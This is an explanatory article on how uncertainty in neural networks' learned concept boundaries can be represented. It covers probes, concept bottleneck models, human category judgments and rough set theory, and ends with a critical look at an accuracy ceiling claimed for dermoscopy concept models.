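# Representing Uncertainty in the Learned Concept Boundaries of Neural Networks

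## Concepts inside a network and what can be uncertain about them

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Along the way it sorts inputs into categories that no programmer wrote down. These categories form during training, when an automatic procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Interpretability researchers try to find which categories correspond to concepts, meaning properties that people have a name for ("striped", "cup", "true statement"). They also try to find the concept boundary, the dividing line in the network's internal space where a concept stops applying.

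Many methods for locating a boundary give each input a score between 0 and 1. Inputs near the boundary score around 0.5, and these are often the ones that matter most in practice, such as an X-ray with a faint shadow that might be a lesion. But a score of 0.5 can have several unrelated causes, which call for different remedies.

### Representations, probes and bottlenecks

At each layer, a network computes a list of numbers called activations. The activations for one input at a chosen layer are that input's representation, a point in a space with one dimension per activation. The encoder is the part of the network that converts the input into this representation.

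Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an image network carries the concept "blue wing". She runs a few hundred photographs of birds through it, saves the representation of each, and labels each photograph 1 or 0 according to whether the bird has a blue wing. Then she trains a small classifier to predict the labels from the representations, leaving the network itself alone. The classifier is a probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

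score(a) = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the representation, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The score is 0.5 exactly where w · a + b = 0. These points form a flat sheet through the space, with higher scores on one side and lower scores on the other. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, this sheet is the concept boundary.

The weights w also define a direction, the one in which the probe's total rises fastest. When researchers use a direction to represent a concept, they call it a concept vector, and one found from labelled examples, as here, is a concept activation vector (CAV). The vector orders the photographs from less to more blue-winged, but the constant b or a person has to set the point where "blue wing" begins. An accurate probe shows that information about the concept can be read from the network, but not that the network uses the concept.

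A concept bottleneck model has concepts built in. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a function g, which maps the input to a list of concept values, followed by a function f, which maps those values to the final label, so the prediction is f(g(x)). In CUB, a dataset of bird photographs often used to test such models, the label is one of 200 species, and researchers commonly keep 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the wing is a particular colour. The values passed from g to f may be hard (0 or 1) or soft (anything between). Because the model works through named concepts, a person can correct it midway. If it finds no bone spurs on an X-ray but the doctor can see them, she overwrites that value and f computes the label again. If she is unsure, a soft value reflects her judgment more honestly.

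Probes can also be used on text, with sentences in place of photographs. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021) examines temperature words in a version of the language model RoBERTa trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Misra and Rayz paired "It is 70 degrees in the living room" with "It is warm in the living room", and did the same for "freezing", "cold", "cool" and "hot". A linear layer computes the score from the representation, as in a probe, but it isn't strictly a probe because the network was trained along with it. At 70 degrees "warm" scored 0.90, "cool" 0.93, "hot" 0.71 and "cold" 0.002. It is unclear what these scores measure. "Cool" and "warm" can't both be over 90 percent probable if they exclude each other, and Misra and Rayz warn against reading the scores as degrees of membership.

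### Ten drawings of a cup

In a much smaller example, we can count everything. Someone has judged each of ten drawings of drinking vessels of various shapes as "cup" or "not cup". A network records only whether each vessel has a handle and whether it is narrow or wide.

| Recorded features | Drawings | Judged "cup" | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handle, narrow | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Handle, wide | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
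| No handle, narrow | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| No handle, wide | 2 | 0 | 0.00 |

All the drawings in a row have the same representation, so any probe must give them the same score. A probe that can score each row separately fits the judgments best when each row's score is the fraction of its drawings judged to be cups. The wide vessels with a handle therefore get 0.5. That number has at least four possible interpretations.

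**The recorded features do not separate the cases.** Perhaps one of the two vessels stands on a saucer and the other is full of soup. The person judging them saw this difference, but the network did not record it. Adding a feature for the saucer splits the 0.5 into a 1 and a 0. Rough set theory starts from this situation.

**The concept applies to a degree.** Perhaps both vessels are halfway between a cup and a bowl, and a judge who had to answer yes or no answered yes for one and no for the other. Adding features would not change this. On this reading, 0.5 describes the vessel itself, as "half full" describes a glass, and is not a probability.

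**Two drawings are too few examples.** If nine in ten wide vessels with handles counted as cups, a random pair would still contain exactly one cup 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Twenty cups among forty such drawings would be strong evidence against a rate of nine in ten, which would produce that result less than once in a billion tries.

**Another training run might have drawn a different boundary.** Consider two rules, "it is a cup if it is narrow" and "it is a cup if it is narrow or has a handle". Each gets eight of the ten drawings right, and no rule that uses only these two features does better. They disagree only about wide vessels with a handle. Training usually starts from random numbers, so different runs may learn different rules. If half the runs learn each rule, the average score for a wide vessel with a handle is 0.5, even though every run scores it 0 or 1. Runs can also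 differ in which features they record at all. The same problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a representation as a sum of learned features.

We can tell these readings apart by changing one thing at a time: recording more about each drawing, letting the judge answer on a scale, collecting more drawings, or training again. More than one reading may hold at once. In the table, the two rules tie only because the recorded features don't distinguish the two wide vessels with handles.

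Real data sets often don't preserve the source of a label's uncertainty. Collins and colleagues ran some of their experiments on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays in which some concept labels are marked "uncertain", and they entered every such label as 0.5. They point out that the mark doesn't show whether a human was in doubt or the doubt came from the process that extracted the labels.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

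Machine learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice) would remain even with more examples of the same kind. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from having too little evidence, so more evidence could remove it.

Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, use an olive to illustrate the two kinds of uncertainty. When asked whether an olive is a fruit, about 60 percent of people say yes. They know plenty about olives and fruit, but the label is fuzzy. Someone who is shown an olive in a martini glass and told it is a "blicket", a word they have never heard, may also be 60 percent sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but this time because they have seen only one example. A plain probe would return the same score in both cases. Wang and colleagues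 propose a Gaussian process probe, which keeps a distribution over classifiers and is meant to tell the two cases apart.

Of the four readings of the wide vessels with handles, the shortage of examples best fits the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It is epistemic because more drawings would remove it. Missing features fit reasonably well as aleatoric uncertainty, if the words "of the same kind" are taken strictly. A thousand more drawings with only handle and width recorded would leave the mixture as it was, while a single new feature might resolve it. The uncertainty is therefore aleatoric relative to what the network records, and it need not be a permanent fact about cups.

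Wang and colleagues classify fuzziness, where something belongs to a concept only to a degree, as aleatoric uncertainty. This is right in one respect, since more examples won't remove it. But their model treats each label as a coin toss whose bias depends on the representation, and this does not fit membership by degree well. If a vessel is halfway between a cup and a bowl, there is no hidden yes or no answer to whether it is a cup, and even someone who knew everything about it could not give a more definite answer than "halfway".

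Variation between training runs also fits badly. It resembles epistemic uncertainty because the doubt is about which boundary to use, but neither more drawings in the same proportions nor more training runs would make one of the two rules correct. The extra drawings would leave the rules tied, and the extra runs would only measure how often the network learns each rule.

### Where people draw the line

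The labels that train a probe usually come from people, so it matters how people label cases near the edge of a category. In the 1970s the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of vessels and asked them to name each one. According to Misra and Rayz, people named the typical shapes consistently but disagreed widely over the intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup.

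Labov turned this into a formula, which Jurafsky and Matsumoto (2017), in *Wittgenstein and Word Meaning*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, reproduce. Let r be how far the ratio of a vessel's width to its depth departs from 1. Up to a limit r_b, people call the vessel a cup. Beyond a second limit r_t they do not. In between they use the word variably, with a probability that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0:

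P("cup") = (r_t − r) / (r_t − r_b)

The limit r_b is a sum to which each of eight features adds something when present. These features include having one handle, a saucer, a tapering shape and use for hot liquids. As an invented example, suppose r_b is 0.5 and r_t is 1. A vessel with r = 0.75 then has an even chance of being called a "cup". If a saucer adds 0.25 to r_b, the same vessel on a saucer is certain to be called a cup. A network that recorded only handle and width would miss the saucer and report a probability between these two. The slides add that context also matters, and that the vessel becomes a bowl when it holds food.

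Labov's probability does not show whether different people hold different fixed views or each person wavers. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, tested both possibilities. Thirty students judged category membership for 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and did so again some weeks later. They agreed with each other, and with their own earlier answers, that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about bookends and some changed their answers. Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, report that overall 17 percent of answers went against the majority and 12 percent changed between sessions. For borderline items, the share of changed answers reached 22 percent, according to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*.

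Borderline items were also common. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items and found that 324 of them, about two thirds, had each received a "yes" from between 5 and 95 percent of the students. The lists mixed clear members, doubtful ones and clear outsiders, so the proportion is weak evidence about categories in general.

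The two overall figures give a rough check on the coin-toss model. Suppose every answer were an independent toss, with one bias per item shared by all the students. If a share m of the answers to an item went against the majority, 2m(1 − m) of the answers to that item would change. This is at least m, because m is never above one half. An average of 17 percent of answers went against the majority, so under this model at least 17 percent should have changed, but only 12 percent did. Part of the disagreement is therefore a stable difference between people. Averaging over annotators mixes this difference with each annotator's own wavering, and a soft label of 0.5 doesn't show how much of each there was.

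Verheyen and colleagues separate two ways in which one person's judgments about a category can change. In degree vagueness, the person keeps the same criterion for a sport, such as physical effort, but changes how much effort is enough for hiking to qualify. In criterial vagueness, the person switches criteria, for example from effort to competition, which lets chess qualify. This resembles the training run that learns a different rule. Sixty students sorted 132 items twice, about a month apart, and changed 16 percent of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish and tools. A statistical model then assigned each student, in each session, to one of two groups with different criteria. For 73 percent of the students, the group changed in at least one of six categories. This figure probably overstates the effect, because Verheyen and colleagues chose categories in which earlier work had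 already found two groups, and a student whom the model could barely place might change group through noise alone.

People's wavering about category membership does not seem to come from a lack of knowledge, so the uncertainty is probably not epistemic. In *The Rumsfeld Effect*, Hampton, Aina and colleagues (2012) gave 32 students statements to judge and repeated the test a week later. Half the students had to answer true or false, and the other half could also answer that they were not completely sure. On general knowledge, consistency was 82 percent without the extra option and 90 percent with it, presumably because people can tell which facts they don't know and say so both times. On category membership, the option made no difference (82 percent without it and 81 percent with it). The groups were small, with sixteen students each, but Hampton and colleagues had a reason to expect this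 result. If people judge membership by comparing an item's similarity to the category with a threshold, an "unsure" option replaces one threshold with two that are each as unsteady as the original, so deciding what is clearly a fruit is no easier than deciding what is a fruit.

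## Indiscernibility and rough sets

The ten drawings of vessels have only four different descriptions among them, and two of these apply to both cups and non-cups. The Polish computer scientist Zdzisław Pawlak developed a theory for such cases in 1982. He assumed that we know objects only through the information recorded about them, so we cannot tell apart objects with the same record. If a concept applies to only some of the objects with the same record, we cannot define it exactly using that information. We can still determine which objects certainly fall under the concept and which possibly do. When these two sets differ, Pawlak calls the concept a rough set.

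### Certain and possible members

Pawlak and Skowron (2007), in *Rudiments of rough sets*, start from a table. Each row is an object from a finite set U, and each column is an attribute a, which gives every object x a value a(x). Two objects are indiscernible with respect to a set of attributes B when they agree on all of it:

x I(B) y if and only if a(x) = a(y) for every a in B

Indiscernibility is an equivalence relation. Every object is indiscernible from itself. If x is indiscernible from y, then y is indiscernible from x, and if y is also indiscernible from z, then so is x. The relation therefore divides U into equivalence classes, with each object in exactly one. B(x) is the class that contains x. In the cup example, B consists of handle and width, and the classes are the four rows of the earlier table.

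Now let X be a concept, here the six drawings judged "cup". The lower approximation contains the objects whose whole class lies inside X. The upper approximation contains the objects whose class has at least one member in X. The boundary region is the difference between the two:

lower(X) = {x : B(x) ⊆ X}

upper(X) = {x : B(x) ∩ X ≠ ∅}

boundary(X) = upper(X) − lower(X)

Only the three narrow vessels with a handle are in the lower approximation of "cup". The upper approximation contains eight drawings, all except the two wide vessels without a handle. The boundary region contains the other five of these eight, which are the two wide vessels with a handle and the three narrow ones without. Three of these five are cups, but we cannot tell which three from handle and width alone. A concept with an empty boundary region is crisp with respect to the attributes in B.

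The accuracy of approximation is the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper, or 3/8 for "cup". Yao, Wong and Lin, in *A review of rough set models*, point out that accuracy can be interpreted as a distance between sets, where one minus the accuracy is the share of possible members that are not certain members. For "not cup" the accuracy is 2/7, although the boundary region is the same five drawings. Pawlak (1984), in *Rough classification*, also defines the quality of a whole classification as the share of all objects that lie in the lower approximation of some category. Three drawings are certainly cups and two certainly aren't, so the quality is 5/10.

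Rough membership gives a number to each object. It is the share of the object's class that falls under the concept:

membership(x) = |B(x) ∩ X| / |B(x)|

For the four classes this gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 0, the same shares as in the original table. Pawlak and Skowron (1993), in *Rough membership functions*, emphasise that the calculation uses observable information about an object, not the object itself. The result is the conditional probability that an object is a cup given its description. Unlike degrees of membership in fuzzy set theory, rough memberships do not combine by a fixed formula. If one of the two wide vessels with a handle is blue, membership in "cup" and in "blue" is 1/2 each. Membership in "blue cup" is 1/2 if the blue vessel is the cup and 0 if it is not.

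These measures differ from accuracy, the share of cases that a classifier gets right. A rule that uses only handle and width gets at most 8 of the 10 drawings right, because it must err at least once in each of the two mixed classes. Deleting the handle column leaves two classes, narrow vessels (five cups out of six) and wide ones (one out of four). Both are mixed, so the quality of classification drops from 0.5 to 0, but the rule "it is a cup if it is narrow" still gets 8 out of 10. Keeping the handle would therefore not improve a training score that counted only right and wrong answers, although without it no drawing can be classified with certainty.

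Rasouli and Karamikabir (2025), in *Expected Confidence Dependency*, criticise the classical measure because it counts a class fully or not at all. They propose averaging a confidence value over the classes, weighted by class size. If the confidence of a class is the share of its most common label, the average for the ten drawings is 0.8 with or without the handle. This measure is steadier, but it does not reflect the loss of certainty.

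### Pawlak's heart patients

Pawlak tried the method on 150 heart patients from a Warsaw hospital. Experts had sorted the patients into six classes by state of health, and seven attributes, each with three to five values, described them. Two of the classes had an accuracy of 1.00. Class 1 had an accuracy of only 0.27, because only four of the fifteen patients who possibly belonged to it certainly did. When Pawlak merged class 1 with class 2, the merged class had an accuracy of 0.93, so the difficulty was mostly in telling these two classes apart.

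He then removed one attribute at a time. Without the sixth attribute, the accuracy for the smallest class, which had four patients, fell from 1.00 to 0.00. It stayed at 1.00 without the second, third, fourth or fifth. Removing a single attribute can therefore leave a perfectly sharp concept with no certain members, though accuracy changes easily in a class of only four patients.

The quality of the whole classification was 0.87, meaning that 131 of the 150 patients had descriptions that determined their class. (One lower approximation is printed as 33 in the table, but it must be 39 to match the accuracy beside it and the overall quality.) The 0.87 is less impressive than it sounds because 104 patients had unique descriptions, and a group of one can't contain patients from different classes. Of the 46 patients who shared a description with someone else, 19 (about 41 percent) were in the boundary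 region. Finer attributes would have given more patients unique descriptions and raised the quality further, whether or not those attributes were related to heart disease.

### Accept, reject or defer

Under Pawlak's definitions, if 999 out of 1,000 vessels with the same description are cups, the single exception puts all 1,000 in the boundary region. Probabilistic rough sets relax this with two thresholds on rough membership. An object counts as a member if its rough membership is above the upper threshold α, and as a non-member if it is below the lower threshold β. Objects between the two thresholds form the boundary region.

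From 1990 onwards Yiyu Yao and colleagues worked out where the thresholds should be. Yao's page *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the three regions as three decisions: accept, reject, or defer. The thresholds then follow from what each decision costs. Let p be the probability that an object with a given description falls under the concept. Suppose that a correct decision costs nothing, a wrong acceptance costs a, a wrong rejection costs r, and a deferral costs d however the case turns out. The expected costs are:

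| Decision | Expected cost |
| --- | --- |
| Accept | (1 − p) · a |
| Reject | p · r |
| Defer | d |

Accepting has no greater expected loss than deferring when p is at least 1 − d/a, so α = 1 − d/a. Rejecting has no greater expected loss than deferring when p is at most d/r, so β = d/r. If α > β, deferring has the lowest expected loss for every p between them.

Suppose either kind of error has a loss of 10 and a deferral, such as asking for a second opinion, has a loss of 4. Then α is 0.6 and β is 0.4. For the narrow vessels without a handle, p is 2/3. Accepting them has an average loss of 3.3 per drawing, compared with 4 for deferring and 6.7 for rejecting, so they leave the boundary region and count as cups. For the wide vessels with a handle, p is 1/2, and deferring still has a lower average loss (4) than accepting or rejecting (5 each). The boundary region shrinks from five drawings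 to two, but one of the six accepted drawings is not a cup.

Pawlak's original regions correspond to α = 1 and β = 0, which are the right thresholds when deferral carries no loss, because any doubt then justifies deferring. If deferral carries at least half the loss of an error, it never lowers the expected loss, and a single cut-off at 0.5 replaces both thresholds. A wide boundary region may therefore reflect a low loss for deferral as much as an unclear concept.

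In another version, the variable precision model, the analyst directly chooses what share of exceptions to tolerate. *Rough sets* (Pawlak and Skowron, 2007) gives a formula for this model with a parameter t below one half. With t = 0.4, a class with at least 60 percent cups counts as cups, and the ten drawings fall into the same regions as before. The costs add a reason for choosing 0.4 over another number.

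Both versions treat p as known, but here it is estimated from only three drawings. If half of all narrow vessels without a handle were cups, a random sample of three would contain two or more cups half the time. Accepting such vessels would have an average loss of 5, more than deferring. The lower approximation has the same weakness, since if only 80 percent of narrow vessels with a handle were cups, a random sample of three would contain only cups 51 percent of the time. "Certain" in rough set theory means certain for the objects in the table. Pawlak and Skowron treat generalizing to new objects as a separate problem of induction from a sample.

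### Similar instead of identical

The heart patients had only seven coarse attributes, and most were still the only member of their equivalence class. A network's representation may contain hundreds of activations, each with many decimal places, and two different photographs will almost never match on all of them. If no two inputs match, every equivalence class has one member, every boundary region is empty and every concept is crisp, however badly the network handles it. To get larger classes, an analyst can round the activations or use the hard concepts of a concept bottleneck model as attributes. An analyst can also group inputs that are similar instead of identical.

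Pawlak and Skowron replace the equivalence class of each object x with a neighbourhood, I(x). The lower approximation of a concept then contains the objects whose neighbourhoods lie entirely inside the concept, and the upper approximation contains those whose neighbourhoods overlap it. In the simplest case, I(x) contains everything similar to x under a tolerance relation. Every object is then similar to itself, and if x is similar to y, y is similar to x, but similarity need not be transitive.

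Suppose six vessels have openings of 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 centimetres, and two vessels are similar if their openings differ by at most 1 centimetre. The 6-centimetre vessel is similar to the 7, and the 7 to the 8, but the 6 is not similar to the 8. Small differences add up, as in the ancient paradox of the bald man that Pawlak and Skowron retell. Removing one hair from a man with 100,000 hairs can't make him bald, and by repeating this step we conclude that a man with no hair isn't bald either.

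Without transitivity, the neighbourhoods overlap and no longer divide the vessels into separate groups. The maximum of 8 out of 10 for the drawings depended on such groups, since a rule had to treat all members of a class alike. A rule that had to treat all similar vessels alike would have to give the same answer for all six, because a chain of similar pairs connects them.

Similarity also makes certainty less stable, because taking the lower approximation of a lower approximation can remove more objects, whereas with equivalence classes it changes nothing. Suppose that the vessels from 6 to 9 centimetres are cups. The lower approximation contains 6, 7 and 8, but not 9, which is similar to the non-cup at 10. The second round removes 8, because it is similar to 9. The third removes 7, and the fourth removes 6, which leaves the set empty.

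Fuzzy rough sets make similarity itself a matter of degree. Let R(x, y) be the similarity of two vessels, which falls evenly from 1 for equal openings to 0 for openings 4 centimetres or more apart. Let X(y) be 1 if y is a cup and 0 if it is not. One standard definition of the lower approximation is then:

lower(x) = the smallest value, over all y, of min(1, 1 − R(x, y) + X(y))

For a yes-or-no concept, this is one minus the similarity of x to the most similar non-cup. The 6 gets 1, the 7 gets 0.75, the 8 gets 0.5, the 9 gets 0.25 and the two non-cups get 0. Repeating the calculation with these degrees as X leaves them unchanged. The erosion stops because small differences now add up along the chain, whereas the tolerance relation rounded each of them down to zero.

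The boundary region depends on how much two objects can differ and still count as similar. If vessels had to be identical to count as similar, the six would have no boundary region, and if a difference of 5 centimetres were allowed, all six would be in it. A potter can interpret a difference in centimetres, but distances between representations have no such natural unit, so the size of a boundary region computed from them depends partly on the analyst's choice of scale. The analyst also has to choose a kind of rough set. *Handbook of Rough Set Extensions and Uncertainty Models* (Fujita and Smarandache, 2026) catalogues more than sixty kinds, which differ mainly in how they group objects and express membership.

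### Is the boundary region a model of vagueness?

Rough set theorists have claimed that the boundary region represents vagueness as well as the limits of a table. Pawlak and Skowron present the theory as a mathematical approach to vagueness and trace it to the logician Gottlob Frege, who compared a concept without a sharp boundary to an area without a sharp line around it. Frege wanted to exclude such concepts from logic. Rough set theory admits them but, as Pawlak, Polkowski and Skowron explain in *Rough Sets*, replaces each with two precise concepts, the lower and upper approximations.

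*Higher order vagueness and rough sets* sets out the objection that the boundary region is itself precise. Five of the ten drawings are definitely in it, and the other five are definitely outside it. Philosophers hold that it is usually unclear where the unclear cases begin, and call this higher-order vagueness. On their view, rough set theory has replaced one sharp line with two, though ordinary usage has none. Hampton and colleagues found that an "unsure" option made category judgments no more consistent, which supports this view because it is hard to explain if people have a stable region of borderline cases.

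Pawlak and Skowron reply that the boundary region is sharp only relative to one set of attributes. An observer who records only width has all ten drawings in the region, while one who also records the handle has five. Pawlak and Skowron add that people learn concepts from samples in a changing environment, so any approximation must keep adapting, and its boundary region moves as it adapts. The region does move during learning, but it is still sharp at each moment. Counting how many observers place a drawing in the boundary region would give a graded result, but it would measure disagreement between observers with different information rather than one person's hesitation over one vessel.

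Tolerance relations offer a better answer than moving lines do. In the row of six vessels, the 8 is in the lower approximation but drops out in the second round. It is certainly a cup, but it is not certain that it is certainly a cup, which is close to what philosophers mean by higher-order vagueness. But after four rounds even the smallest vessel is gone, and each round still produces a set with sharp edges.

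Wolski gives a different defence in *Science and Semantics*, one that accepts the sharp edges. He argues that Frege's demand for sharp boundaries comes closest to how scientists treat vague words such as "obese". A researcher who counts obese patients needs a cut-off, even though ordinary speakers have none. Wolski reads rough set theory as a modified form of supervaluationism, the view that a vague statement is true if it is true under every way of making the vague word precise. Similarly, an object is in the lower approximation if the concept applies to every object with the same description. This is a good defence of replacing a vague concept for some purpose, but the replacement doesn't describe how people use the original word.

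A new attribute can also make the boundary region vanish. If each drawing is given a serial number as an attribute, every drawing has its own class, and "cup" becomes crisp without showing us anything about where cups end. As a partial answer, Pawlak and Skowron recommend balancing the accuracy of an approximation against the length of the rules that describe it, so that the rules also work for unseen objects. Serial numbers fail that test because a rule based on them is just a list of the drawings.

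The answer is only partial because a sensible attribute can have the same effect. If the borderline vessels that the judge called cups happened to be the ones with saucers, adding a saucer column would empty the boundary region, even if the judge had found all those vessels halfway between a cup and a bowl. The theory assumes that each drawing either is or isn't a cup, and that only the description is too coarse. *An information-based discussion of borderline cases* sets out the opposing view that some predicates apply by degree, so looking for a precise boundary is meaningless. Dubois and Prade compare fuzzy sets to the shades of grey in an image and rough sets to the size of its pixels, a comparison that Pawlak and Skowron quote with approval. In these terms, adding attributes makes the pixels smaller but doesn't remove the shades of grey.

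Repeated judgments, like those McCloskey and Glucksberg collected, show the difference. Suppose a table has one row per judgment, and a student called the same vessel a cup in one session but not in the other. The two rows match on every attribute of the vessel. Adding a column for the date would separate them and make "cup" crisp again, but the date describes the session rather than the vessel.

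## Rough sets applied to a network's concept layer

A hard concept bottleneck model reduces each input to a row of named concepts with a few possible values each, and these rows form the kind of table that rough set theory needs. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied the theory to Derm7pt, a set of skin-lesion images that researchers use to test such models. They found that the annotated concepts do not determine the diagnosis for almost a third of the images, and derived from this a limit on the accuracy of any hard concept bottleneck model. Their counts are correct, but the limit applies to fewer models than they claim.

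### Fifty mixed profiles

Derm7pt has 1,011 images, and 252 show melanoma. For each lesion, annotators recorded seven features from a melanoma checklist: pigment network, streaks, pigmentation, regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded), dots and globules, visible blood vessels, and a hazy patch called a blue-whitish veil. Each feature has a few possible values; dots and globules, for instance, may be absent, regular or irregular.

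Nápoles and colleagues call a combination of seven values a concept profile. The images have 305 different profiles, and the images that share a profile form an equivalence class. In 255 profiles, covering 705 images, either every lesion is a melanoma or none is. The other 50 profiles, covering 306 images, are inconsistent because they include both melanomas and other lesions. The boundary region therefore contains 30.3 percent of the data set, and the quality of classification is 705/1,011, or about 0.70.

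Irregular dots and globules appear in 79 percent of the boundary images and 29 percent of the rest. When they occur with a blue-whitish veil, 73 percent of the lesions are melanomas, compared with 36 percent without the veil. The 154 images with irregular dots and globules but no veil make up half of the boundary region.

The boundary region contains 136 of the 252 melanomas (54 percent) but only 170 of the 759 other lesions (22 percent). Nápoles and colleagues conclude that the checklist discriminates less well for melanoma than for other lesions. However, a gap in this direction would appear even if the checklist were useless, because melanomas are rarer. If every profile had three images and a quarter of all images were melanomas, spread at random, a melanoma would share its profile with another kind of lesion 94 percent of the time, while a lesion of another kind would share its profile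 with a melanoma 44 percent of the time. Still, the 54 percent figure means that diagnosing melanoma from these seven annotations alone would be difficult.

### How the ceiling follows

Consider any classifier that sees only the seven annotated values. It has to give every image in a profile the same answer. In the consistent profiles it can get all 705 images right. In a mixed profile it does best by choosing the more common diagnosis, and it gets the remaining images wrong. One mixed profile, for example, contains four lesions with irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a veil. Two of the four are melanomas, so either answer is right exactly twice. Over all 50 mixed profiles, the images with the more common diagnosis add up to 226. The best possible accuracy is therefore:

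(705 + 226) / 1,011 = 931 / 1,011 ≈ 0.921

A rule that picks each profile's more common diagnosis reaches this figure exactly, so the bound can't be any lower. The same reasoning gave a maximum of 8 out of 10 for the drawings of cups. For comparison, a rule that always answers "not melanoma" gets 75.1 percent.

Nápoles and colleagues conclude from this theorem that no hard concept bottleneck model can exceed 92.1 percent accuracy on the full data set, however it is trained. They add that any concept bottleneck model with a higher reported accuracy must be using information from outside the concepts.

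### Removing the mixed profiles

Experts could re-annotate the images or record additional concepts that separate the mixed cases. Both would be expensive, so Nápoles and colleagues removed images instead, in two ways. Symmetric filtering removes all 306 boundary images. The remaining 705 are fully consistent but include only 116 melanomas, about one for every five other lesions, down from one for every three. Asymmetric filtering removes only the 170 harmless lesions in the mixed profiles, which leaves 841 images. It keeps every melanoma because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm in screening.

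The study describes the asymmetric set as still partly inconsistent, with a ceiling of 83.2 percent. This looks like a mistake. Removing the harmless lesions leaves only melanomas in the formerly mixed profiles, so every profile is consistent and the ceiling is 100 percent. The figure of 83.2 percent equals 841/1,011, which is the accuracy on the full data set of a rule that calls every mixed profile melanoma. That rule makes 170 errors, all false alarms, whereas the majority rule makes 80. The extra errors can be worthwhile only if a missed melanoma is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, which is easy to believe.

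Nápoles and colleagues then trained hard concept bottleneck models on the filtered images, using 19 standard image networks as encoders. Each encoder predicts one value for each of the seven concepts, and a small two-layer network computes the diagnosis from these values. The encoder learns only from the concept annotations, because the training signal from the diagnosis cannot reach it. The table gives the lowest and highest test scores among the 19 networks. Label F1 gives the two diagnoses equal weight, and the baseline is calculated from each filtered set as a whole.

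| | Symmetric filtering | Asymmetric filtering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | 705 | 841 |
| Accuracy of always answering "not melanoma" | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Label accuracy | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| Label F1 | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Concept accuracy | 0.45 to 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.70 |

The encoder EfficientNet-B5 did best under symmetric filtering and EfficientNet-B7 under asymmetric filtering. An accuracy of 0.90 is less impressive than it sounds when a constant answer gets 0.84, and three of the networks fell below that baseline. (Training gave extra weight to melanomas, which trades some accuracy for finding more of them.)

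These experiments do not test the ceiling, because Nápoles and colleagues trained no model on the full data set. They also filtered the test images, so the symmetric scores cover only lesions whose annotated profile determines the diagnosis. In three-way decision terms, they deferred 30 percent of the cases, which a clinic would still have to diagnose, and left them out of the score.

### Annotated and predicted concepts

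The proof of the ceiling holds only if the classifier gives the same diagnosis to images with the same annotated profile. But *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a hard concept bottleneck model as computing the label from its own predicted concepts, rounded to yes or no. If the encoder predicts different concepts for two images with the same annotations, the model can give them different diagnoses.

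Such differences must be common when concept accuracy is about 0.70. If errors on the seven concepts were independent, the encoder would reproduce the whole annotated profile for only about 8 percent of images (0.7⁷). Errors probably cluster in difficult images, so the real share may be higher, but it will still be far from 100 percent.

A model could exceed the ceiling with very few concept errors. The majority rule gets 80 images wrong. Suppose an encoder reproduces every annotation except one concept on each of these images, and each error moves the image to a profile that is otherwise unused or has the right diagnosis. The label predictor could then get all 1,011 images right, with a concept accuracy of 98.9 percent (80 errors in 7,077 values). So the corollary doesn't follow from the theorem.

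An example from the study shows how this could happen without any trickery. A melanoma and a seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, have the same profile, in which hairpin-shaped blood vessels are the only feature present. Nápoles and colleagues state that no concept bottleneck model can classify both correctly. Yet they describe the photographs differently, with regular, localized pigmentation and hairpin vessels in the keratosis, and diffuse, irregular pigmentation and irregular vessels in the melanoma, though they add that dermatologists would have to confirm this. If they are right, an encoder that had learned these features from other images might give the two lesions different profiles, and the label predictor could then classify both correctly. The encoder would lose concept accuracy only because its output differed from a faulty annotation.

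Evidence from bird photographs suggests that predicted concepts can carry more information about the label than annotated ones. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, trained several classifiers to name the species from the concepts an annotator had marked for each photograph. The best classifier got 37.5 percent of test images right. They also trained a concept bottleneck model on the same annotations, rounded its predicted concepts to yes or no, and fitted a linear probe to these rounded predictions. The probe got 52 percent right, although the predictions matched the annotations only 80 percent of the time.

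The comparison is inexact because the 37.5 percent is what classifiers learned, whereas the 92.1 percent is a calculated maximum. Saralajew and colleagues say that their figure is not a strict upper bound. Their model also let the species labels influence the encoder, which the Derm7pt models do not allow. When they blocked this influence and limited each concept score to a small patch of the image, the probe on the rounded concepts reached only 22 percent. Because they changed several things at once, it is unclear how far a model like those of Nápoles and colleagues could exceed what its annotations support.

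*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines task leakage as a predicted concept carrying more information about the label than the true concept does. This definition applies to hard predictions as well as soft ones, although leakage is better known in soft ones and Nápoles and colleagues regard hard concepts as resistant to it by construction. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that some leakage is necessary for good accuracy when the concept set lacks something the task requires. On that view, the mixed profiles in Derm7pt are a reason to allow some leakage, whereas Nápoles and colleagues take them as a reason to delete images.

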